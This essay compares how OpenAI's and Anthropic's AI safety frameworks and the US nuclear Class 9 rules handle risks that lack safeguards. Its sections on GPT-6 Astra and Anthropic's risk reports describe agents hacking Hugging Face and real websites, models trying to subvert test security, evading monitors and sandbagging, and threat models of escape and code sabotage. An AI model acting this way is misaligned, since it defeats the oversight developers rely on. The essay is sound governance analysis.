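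## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its entry criteria for risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a document first published in December 2023, sets out the criteria the company uses to decide which severe risks to watch. Anyone can use these criteria to work out whether a risk with no countermeasure would make the company's list.

The framework covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Version 2, from April 2025, still appears to be current. OpenAI applied it to a new model in September 2026 and announced no replacement on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

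### The five criteria

OpenAI starts from capabilities, such as skill at hacking, and considers what harm each could lead to. It tracks a capability most closely if the resulting risk meets all five criteria below. The right-hand column applies the criteria to a risk that OpenAI tracks, that of a novice using AI to make a known biological weapon.

| Criterion | What it requires | The novice with a biological weapon |
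|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm | The model supplies laboratory advice that the novice lacks |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm | Testers compare the model's laboratory troubleshooting with that of biologists |
| Severe | The path could lead to harm above OpenAI's bar | An epidemic could kill thousands |
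| Net new | Nobody could cause the same outcome with the tools of 2021 | Novices could not do this in 2021, even if some experts could |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can remedy it | Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading |

An old kind of attack counts as "net new" if AI makes it possible at a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a less skilled attacker.

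The last criterion matters most for unmitigated risks. A harm that nobody could repair meets it even if the harm builds up slowly, so a lack of remedies makes a risk more likely to be listed. This criterion concerns what people can do after the harm has happened, not whether they can prevent it. None of the other criteria concerns prevention either, so a risk can meet all five before anyone has a safeguard against it.

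If OpenAI cannot find a test that closely tracks the danger, the risk fails the second criterion, however severe and irreparable the harm would be. Unlike the factory safety committee in the earlier example, OpenAI requires a way to measure a risk but not a way to mitigate it.

### What each list requires

Risks that meet the criteria become Tracked Categories. Those that fall short but could still contribute to severe harm can become Research Categories.

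| | Tracked Categories | Research Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Nuclear and radiological weapons, and four categories concerning a model's autonomy and its ability to evade tests and controls |
| Thresholds | High and Critical | None |
| Testing | OpenAI tests every model the framework covers before release | OpenAI works on developing rigorous tests |
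| Other duties | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Work out in more detail how harm could occur, and publish summaries of findings where feasible |

A model reaches the High threshold if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a High model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find unknown flaws in many of the best-defended systems and exploit them without human help.

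OpenAI staff write up the test results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. If a model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a report on its safeguards and the risk that remains, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

OpenAI commits itself to particular work on each entry in the research list and to periodic reviews, so the list does more than label risks as needing further research. Some entries can also affect a release. For instance, if a model reaches High in a tracked area and testers find that it can undermine its own safeguards, OpenAI's listed response is to require an argument that the safeguards would still work. But the framework describes these responses only as "potential", and no research category has a deadline or a level that would by itself stop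 a release.

### Measurement as the filter

Nuclear weapons show how the second criterion can exclude a serious risk. OpenAI tracked them in 2023, together with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, then moved them to the research list in 2025. OpenAI says much of the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, so measurement was not the only consideration. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about nuclear weapons and tests whether they do. A risk can therefore be left off the main list even if it has a countermeasure, and can be on the list without one.

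The market crash from the first worked example would probably fail the same criterion. Its path is plausible, the losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors would feel them immediately. But the crash comes from many firms' systems reacting to one another, so testing one OpenAI model would reveal little about how likely it was. Gradual disempowerment might well count as irremediable, but OpenAI would have no single-model test for it either.

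OpenAI has a good reason to ask for measurements. Its main promise is to withhold a model that crosses a threshold until the model has adequate safeguards, and it could not apply that promise if nobody could detect the crossing. This justifies having no threshold yet for a risk that can't be measured, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the risk is. The research list partly addresses this problem by assigning OpenAI the task of developing the missing tests.

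OpenAI's public summary of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives the same five criteria but then describes the Tracked Categories as established areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". Having safeguards is not an entry criterion, though this wording could suggest it is. If it were, a risk without safeguards could never become a tracked one. The description is also inaccurate, because the framework specifies no safeguards for any of the three tracked areas at the Critical level.

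The phrase "mature evaluations" was also generous, since being able to measure a capability at the High level evidently did not guarantee being able to measure it at Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released seventeen months later, introduces three new tests for Critical biological capability and retires two old ones. One retired test required the model to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model in training inferred that only one would, because a label in the test software included the words "single_true". OpenAI chose provisional pass marks for the new tests with the help of a survey of fourteen outside experts, and acknowledges that setting them was difficult.

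### Persuasion leaves the list and partly returns

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do. A model would be Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI described such a model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. It proposed testing whether AI-written articles changed political opinions, and whether a digital "friend" was more persuasive than a real person.

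Version 2 removed persuasion from the framework without moving it to the research list. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria and that the framework is limited to its definition of severe harm, but didn't say which criterion persuasion failed. The measurement criterion seems unlikely, since the company had proposed tests for persuasion in 2023. Severity is more likely, since a manipulated election can do enormous damage that nobody can express in deaths or financial losses.

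OpenAI also gave a reason unrelated to the five criteria, writing that many of the challenges require solutions at a "systemic or societal level". This resembles Google DeepMind's reason for setting structural risks aside, and it is the clearest case in the framework of a countermeasure affecting which risks are included. OpenAI continued to prohibit political manipulation with its products, investigate influence operations and support work on labelling the origin of AI content. But an extraordinarily persuasive model would no longer reach a threshold at which OpenAI had promised to withhold it.

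Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change under a headline that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". This is a fair criticism of the framework, but it goes further than OpenAI's explanation, which was about where the company would handle persuasion. The main loss was testing before release. Investigators who look for influence operations among existing users can find a campaign only after it has begun.

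OpenAI partly brought persuasion back in May 2026, when it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under new laws in California and the European Union. The document covers the same four areas as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: cyber offence, weapons (including nuclear ones), loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

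OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, though it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It gives harmful manipulation a heading but no tiers. OpenAI is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The new laws led OpenAI to name the risk again, but without the graded thresholds of 2023.

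Monitoring does lead to some action. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted AI-enabled "false front" operations, a form of influence campaign. Whether such action is enough depends on how persuasive models become, which the 2023 tests were meant to measure.

### The blank at the Critical level

For each tracked area, a table in the framework lists the safeguards required at each threshold. The High entries refer to detailed standards for security and misuse. The Critical entry is essentially the same for all three areas and requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

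OpenAI dealt with an unmitigated risk unusually clearly by naming the danger, admitting that it had not yet worked out the safeguards, and making stopping development the default. In April 2025 it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. Anthropic, a rival developer, also left some of its higher safety levels undefined at first.

The instruction does not require OpenAI to publish what it has "specified", so the company could end a halt by writing an internal document that nobody outside could check. It is also unclear whether the halt begins when a model might be Critical or only once OpenAI has decided that it is. The 2023 version was stricter in one respect, because it required the risk to be back down to High, with mitigations in place, before development could continue. It also made an explicit exception for work that improved safety, which the 2025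 version lacks.

Even the High standard is vague, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The standard requires OpenAI's safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and AI Lab Watch argues that this "doesn't really say anything" because the same words would suit any level of danger. The framework lists examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but it sets no scores they must reach. If a future Critical standard were written the same way, outsiders would learn little from it about when development could safely resume.

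### Astra reaches the blank

OpenAI faced this situation in the summer of 2026. It began when AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's next evaluations of Astra, a more capable model it was still developing, raised a similar concern, although the agents had not used Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
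| After the Hugging Face incident | Paused some training of its newest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller-scale training continued |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
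| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The evidence for the Critical finding was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. On a test built from recently disclosed flaws, the model also found and used two that nobody had reported.

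In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra development activities that fell short of its stricter controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, "as required by" the framework, but the framework uses the word "halt". The two-week training pause was broader, but OpenAI attributes it to the Hugging Face incident, so it is poor evidence that the Critical entry worked as written.

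OpenAI can be interpreted as having followed its rule. On 7 August it had found only that Astra might be Critical, and it had specified new safeguards by the time it reached a firm conclusion. But under this interpretation, the halt lasted no time at all. The interpretation also does not fit well with the company's usual caution. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. If it had done the same with the halt, it would have stopped development on 7 August until it had specified the safeguards.

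OpenAI does not appear to have published the missing standard. The closest thing is the list of requirements in its announcements about Astra. *Path to Astra* requires safeguards, both during development and before release, against malicious people using the model and against the model itself taking unauthorised actions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the main controls. OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and from other internal systems, and set up automated monitoring of everything Astra did with tools. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

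OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone increased the computing needed for the monitored activity by about 20 per cent, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. An entry that listed no safeguards therefore led to action, although the Hugging Face incident makes it hard to know how much of this OpenAI would have done anyway.

The results were encouraging too. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also gave both models very difficult hacking tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI had not published a score that Astra needed to reach, so outsiders can see that the safeguards improved but not whether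 they met a standard. OpenAI also set the requirements and judged the results itself while it had a product waiting. It released Astra 27 days after first reporting that the model might be Critical, and at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. It could also deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. Both abilities are on the research list, which has no thresholds, but they affect how far anyone can trust the safeguards and test results for the tracked areas. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Six days later, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting.

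In August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and by late November it had announced further safety measures, though apparently no Critical standard. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI offered early guidelines and was still working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers containment, alignment tests and monitoring from training to release. For Critical models in biology and AI self-improvement, the published Preparedness Framework still requires OpenAI to halt development until the safeguards are specified.

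### How many risks the framework covers

Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined version 2 in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object or a text makes people more or less able to do. Applied to a company policy, the theory sorts actions by whether the wording demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows them. They compared the framework with the risks in the AI Risk Repository and found that it requests evaluation of only a small minority of them.

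That finding is a useful measure of breadth, but it is a weaker criticism than it may sound. The repository includes harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, which OpenAI never meant to cover in a document about harms on the scale of thousands of deaths. A count also gives a minor risk the same weight as a catastrophic one. OpenAI deals with many less severe harms through other policies, so a team may still be working on a risk that is absent from this framework.

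The claim in the title of Coggins and colleagues' paper, that the framework does not guarantee any mitigation, depends mostly on who makes the decisions. They point out that the chief executive may release a model with dangerous capabilities. The framework supports this, since the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations and the leadership can act without it. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions, but this check does not guarantee mitigation. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided it says so publicly, remains more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

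Analyzing the framework's wording cannot establish what OpenAI will do. In the Astra episode, OpenAI added monitoring that the framework had not specifically required, but stopped less than a literal reading of "halt" would suggest. Coggins and colleagues show how much the document leaves to OpenAI's discretion, and the events of 2026 are a first indication of how the company uses that discretion.

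### The search for unlisted risks

OpenAI used to be more explicit about looking for risks that nobody had thought of. In the 2023 version of the framework, it called its list of tracked risks "almost certainly not exhaustive" and gave its Preparedness team the job of watching for "unknown unknowns". If the team found a new category of risk, it was supposed to argue for adding that category to the list. The team would report its findings monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board.

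The sample scorecard in that version had a row for unknown unknowns, with the risk rated low both before and after mitigation. The ratings were only placeholders, but it is hard to see how anyone could honestly rate risks that nobody had identified. The useful part of the framework's approach to these risks was that it gave a team the duty to search for them.

Version 2 no longer gives a named team the task of looking for new risks. OpenAI now relies on a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and outside experts. It has also committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, which could turn up a new risk. The list of changes in version 2 includes the lower priority of safety drills, but no reason for dropping the team's task.

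## Anthropic's safety levels and the levels left undefined

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's first framework. Anthropic put off specifying the safeguards for its most dangerous models, as OpenAI did for its Critical level. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped defining future levels by their safeguards. The rewritten policy makes it easier to see which protections are missing, but it rarely requires Anthropic to wait for them.

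### The levels of 2023

Anthropic modelled the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in its first policy on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The policy paired each level of capability with the mitigations needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the announcement of the rewritten policy, says that Anthropic described only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail.

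Anthropic made two promises that kept the undefined levels from becoming a loophole. It would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level. It would also, according to the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), define "ASL-N+1 evaluations by the time we develop ASL-N models", so tests for ASL-4 had to exist by the time Anthropic built an ASL-3 model. If those tests then detected a danger that nobody knew how to contain, Anthropic would have had to pause.

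Version 2.0, in October 2024, began to separate dangers from safeguards. "ASL" had referred to both models and safeguards, but now referred only to a group of safeguards. Anthropic listed the dangerous capabilities separately, as thresholds, and kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic dropped the promise to define the next level's tests. It explained that capabilities do not naturally arrive in discrete levels, which is fair, since a model might become good at AI research long before it could help with a new weapon. It also named more of the capabilities that would need protection beyond ASL-3. But it replaced the promise with a commitment to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, which it could do without filling the gaps in the list. Less than two months later, Anthropic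 released its first model under ASL-3 protections, which is when the original promise would have come due.

By early 2026, Anthropic was also having trouble telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. On 10 February, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and replaced the policy two weeks later.

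### Plans and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) begins with a collective action problem. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. In Version 3.0, Anthropic argues that this commitment could make the world less safe. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

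Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The policy lists both in a table with four rows and three columns: a capability threshold, what Anthropic plans to do about it, and what every frontier developer should do. Anthropic is more confident about some rows than others. Its expectations in the newest version, 3.4 from July 2026, are as follows.

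| AI systems that could … | Does Anthropic expect to meet its own recommendation? |
|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | No expectation given |
| Commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Yes, without a guarantee |
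| Automate or greatly accelerate research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons | It expects to lead the industry, but cannot guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be |

The recommendations contain few fixed requirements. Anthropic admits that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which mitigations it will then need. It asks developers for a strong argument that the danger is contained. For sabotage, a developer might at first argue that its models are not capable enough. Later it would probably need to add monitoring, access restrictions, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive people. Anthropic still uses ASL labels for its current safeguards, but it found lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid".

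This fixes a fault in the 2023 scheme, because Anthropic can now describe a danger and say what a developer would have to show even if nobody has invented a safeguard against it. The new difficulty, which Anthropic concedes, is that people disagree about what makes an argument strong. Anthropic would like independent bodies to judge the arguments, preferably under national regulation. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision about Anthropic's own case.

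### The row on automated research

The gap between plan and recommendation is clearest in the last row, which covers AI that could do the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic currently tests for this ability only in AI research, because progress there is easier to assess and could quickly lead to all the other dangers in the table.

Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. In the second, AI progress reaches double both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

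Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Suppose in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined factor of 9. At double the rate, the factor would be 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays the same.

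The table below matches each part of the recommendation with the nearest items in Anthropic's plan.

| What a developer should be able to argue | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| No user, even with the backing of a leading state, becomes much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it | Complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security, and get better at finding ways round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them |
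| Even a malicious insider with full access gets no significant help in causing a catastrophe | Log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff and from AI systems |
| The models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves | Assess the models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings |

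The recommendations describe results, but most of the plan consists of activities. Anthropic could finish its security projects and still be unable to keep out a leading state's hackers. It expects that keeping them out would take roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, but its plan does not commit it to reaching that level. Logs may help Anthropic catch a malicious insider, but the recommendation calls for controls strong enough to restrict even the chief executive. Anthropic could also complete its assessment of a model's goals and get a worrying answer, and the row does not require it to stop if that happens.

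Anthropic is at least doing the work it planned. It had launched the security projects by April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company also met its goal for finding weaknesses almost three months early, in October, using an automated system that it compared with its paid outside testers. That comparison covered filters against biological weapons, so it provides little evidence about theft or insiders.

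### What the Risk Reports reveal

Version 3 also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must describe each threat, the evidence about its models, the mitigations in place and how well they work. It must then assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. It must also disclose noteworthy departures from mitigations described in an earlier report. These reports can therefore include a threat that has no mitigation, and the 2026 reports contain an example.

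Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) considers a moderately well-funded group that uses AI to develop a new chemical or biological weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Its summary lists only one current mitigation, "ongoing capabilities monitoring", which may show Anthropic that the danger has grown but does not reduce it. Anthropic had filters, called classifiers, that block requests about known weapons, but they did not cover all the research that might lead to new ones. Extending them that far could obstruct useful biology. Anthropic wrote that it was "not clear to us whether there is a path" to very low risk that would justify the downsides for society.

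Anthropic had partly mitigated the threat by removing some dangerous material from the model's training data, though it warned that a sophisticated thief might be able to undo this. It rated the risk low, "with substantial uncertainty", mainly because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. This protection weakens as models become more capable. The evidence that Opus 4.6 lacked the capability was mixed. On questions about creative biological engineering, the model scored 0.60 and people with doctorates scored 0.14. But when experts used it to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, their protocols averaged 5.6 critical errors, and Anthropic had decided beforehand that 1.8 or more would rule out the danger.

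Naming the threat led to some action. Version 3.0 of the policy commits Anthropic to extending its existing protections to the most likely routes to new weapons once a model crosses the threshold, and to giving policymakers proposals for early detection. In May, Anthropic redefined the threshold to cover models that can stand in for scarce experts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that this ignores other ways a model could help. The revision was stricter in another respect, because a weapon now counts if it could do damage comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas before the damage had to be far worse.

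The February report was less convincing about automated research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of 16 staff, in which it counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating it completely. METR agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own tests.

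Anthropic expressed more concern in later reports. In an April update about its Mythos Preview model, it wrote that it would have to accelerate its "progress on risk mitigations" to keep risks low. Axios reported that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

The August report also revealed that one mitigation had not been working everywhere. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the classifiers had been inactive for those chats over 11 months. The February report had listed classifiers among Anthropic's protections, so readers had no reason to suspect a gap. This is the kind of blind spot described earlier, in which a risk has a safeguard only on paper. Anthropic disclosed the lapse, as its policy requires, but only after it had lasted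 most of a year.

The reports are weaker on threats Anthropic has not listed. Anthropic must explain how it chooses which threats to list, but it concentrates on the few it considers most important. Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyber attacks are not among them. Gradual disempowerment has no row in the policy's table either; the nearest entry covers sudden shifts in power from rapid research.

In its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, Anthropic argues that the risk from misalignment is low, partly on the grounds that "threat modeling is sufficient". It examines eight ways a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, such as planting flaws in code or escaping from the company's computers. Mowshowitz objects that dealing with these eight does not show that Anthropic could deal with a ninth. Success against the eight would be good evidence about unexpected dangers only if Anthropic had built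 its defences without knowing which dangers were on its list.

Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem in time. In one evaluation, AI systems had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a later review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

### Visible gaps and the duty to stop

Anthropic presents the new policy partly as a way to be open about what is missing. It uses the industry-wide recommendations as a target for its own work on mitigations and promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the Risk Reports, but now credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it did not have to, "some of it rather alarming".

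The opposing view is that Anthropic gave up its obligation to stop when mitigations are missing. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing, which supports this view. Mowshowitz regrets the general loss of "if-then commitments", in which a company agrees in advance what it will do if a certain danger appears. Mowshowitz expects developers to change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but to act on an obvious danger even if it falls short of a threshold. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release.

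Version 3.4 still requires a delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic must wait until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither rule applies in a close race with a careless competitor, when missing mitigations could matter most. In other cases, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause but could decide against it.

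Both views seem right to me. The new policy is better at naming dangers that lack a safeguard, but it does less to make Anthropic act on them. The old obligation, however, may have been weaker than it looked. Anthropic dropped one of the two original promises shortly before it came due and replaced the other before reaching a level it had not defined, so nobody knows whether the company would have stopped.

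*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told the US securities regulator in November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. The 2024 policy would have barred it from continuing training without adequate safeguards, whereas version 3.4 relies on Anthropic's list of planned work and the two rules about competitors.

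Outsiders can't easily judge how large the gap is, either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agreed the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner reports that Anthropic publicly estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version of the report. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

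The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic based its November decision on its overall rate of progress and on models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. It is therefore unclear whether the decision triggers the review or either of the rules about delay.

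## Nuclear accidents beyond the design basis, 1971 to 1989

American nuclear regulators once had a top category, Class 9, for dangers that exceeded their safeguards, much as OpenAI and Anthropic have had. It covered the worst accidents a reactor could have, and from 1971 to 1980 power companies did not have to discuss them in their environmental reports. Unlike the AI frameworks, this scheme has ended, and a serious accident happened while it was in use.

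### The design basis accident

A design basis accident is one that engineers design a nuclear plant's safety systems to withstand. They assume a particular failure, such as a break in a large pipe carrying cooling water, and add equipment until the plant can withstand it. After such a break, an emergency cooling system floods the fuel with water, and the containment, a thick shell around the reactor, holds in any radioactive material that escapes. An accident goes beyond the design basis if more fails than the engineers assumed. For example, if the pipe breaks and the emergency cooling also fails, the fuel can melt.

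Experts knew about such accidents early on. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 study of a pipe break in which both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. The study estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

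In 1966, experts realised that in the large new reactors a melting core might burn through its steel vessel and breach the containment, so the failure of one safeguard could defeat another. Some of the AEC's advisers wanted stronger containments. General Electric, which built reactors, preferred to make the emergency cooling so reliable that no core would ever melt, and an AEC task force endorsed this approach. The AEC then redirected its safety research from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of emergency cooling, so the choice of countermeasure had begun to determine which accidents people studied. An industry association said that research into extreme accidents was unnecessary because a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur".

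### Nine classes of accident

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before major decisions, such as licensing a reactor. In December 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) proposed an annex to its regulations that sorted reactor accidents into nine classes for use in these statements. In early 1980 Harold Denton, the director of reactor regulation at the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, attached the full text of the annex to a draft staff paper, *Accident Considerations Under NEPA*.

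| Class | Accidents | Did applicants have to evaluate the consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trivial incidents | No |
| 2 and 3 | Small releases outside the containment, and failures of radioactive waste equipment | Yes |
| 4 and 5 | Leaks of radioactive material from the fuel into the cooling systems | Yes |
| 6 and 7 | Accidents during refuelling or the handling of spent fuel | Yes |
| 8 | Design basis accidents, such as a large pipe break | Yes |
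| 9 | Sequences of failures more severe than the design basis | No |

For the classes that applicants did evaluate, the AEC prescribed how well they should assume the safeguards would work. If a crane dropped a bundle of fuel under water, for example, applicants were to assume that the water let through one part in 500 of the escaping iodine and that a charcoal filter then caught 99 per cent of that, leaving one part in 50,000. The calculation has the same form as the residual risk formula given earlier, but the effectiveness of each mitigation was fixed in advance, so it could not show what would happen if the filter failed.

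The AEC acknowledged that Class 9 accidents could have severe consequences. It excluded them from analysis because it considered their probability "so small that their environmental risk is extremely low", citing the plant's multiple physical barriers, quality assurance, testing and conservative design. These safeguards therefore both defined Class 9, which covered accidents that exceeded them, and justified leaving it unanalysed. An applicant could also omit a Class 8 accident by showing that precautions had reduced its risk to the level of Class 9.

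Safeguards that fail independently will rarely all fail at once, so this reasoning is not circular. But it requires reliable failure rates and good evidence of independence, and the AEC had little of either. Wellock reports that the AEC judged the probability of a Class 9 accident to be one in 100 million, but the annex gave no figure or supporting analysis. In April 1972 the AEC's director of reactor licensing wrote that attaching technically defensible probabilities to Class 9 accidents was "not possible at this time".

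In a dispute about emergency shutdown systems, General Electric put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a senior technical adviser at the AEC, called General Electric's estimate "nonsense". One reason the estimates differed so much was that a single fault can disable several backups at once, as a manufacturing defect had done to the shutdown relays of a West German reactor.

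### What the exemption did in practice

Members of the public objected to the annex as soon as it appeared. They pointed out that the AEC had offered no analysis showing that Class 9 accidents were improbable enough to ignore, and that prescribing the assumptions would not produce an objective result. Neither the AEC nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over its regulatory work in 1975, answered them or made the annex a final rule, but their staff followed it as interim guidance.

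The resulting reviews were cursory. According to the NRC's *NEPA Review of Accident Risks*, the accident section of an impact statement was typically two pages of text and a one-page table. Denton estimated that each section took about one person-day of work. This mattered because the impact statement was usually the only licensing document that many people outside the agency read.

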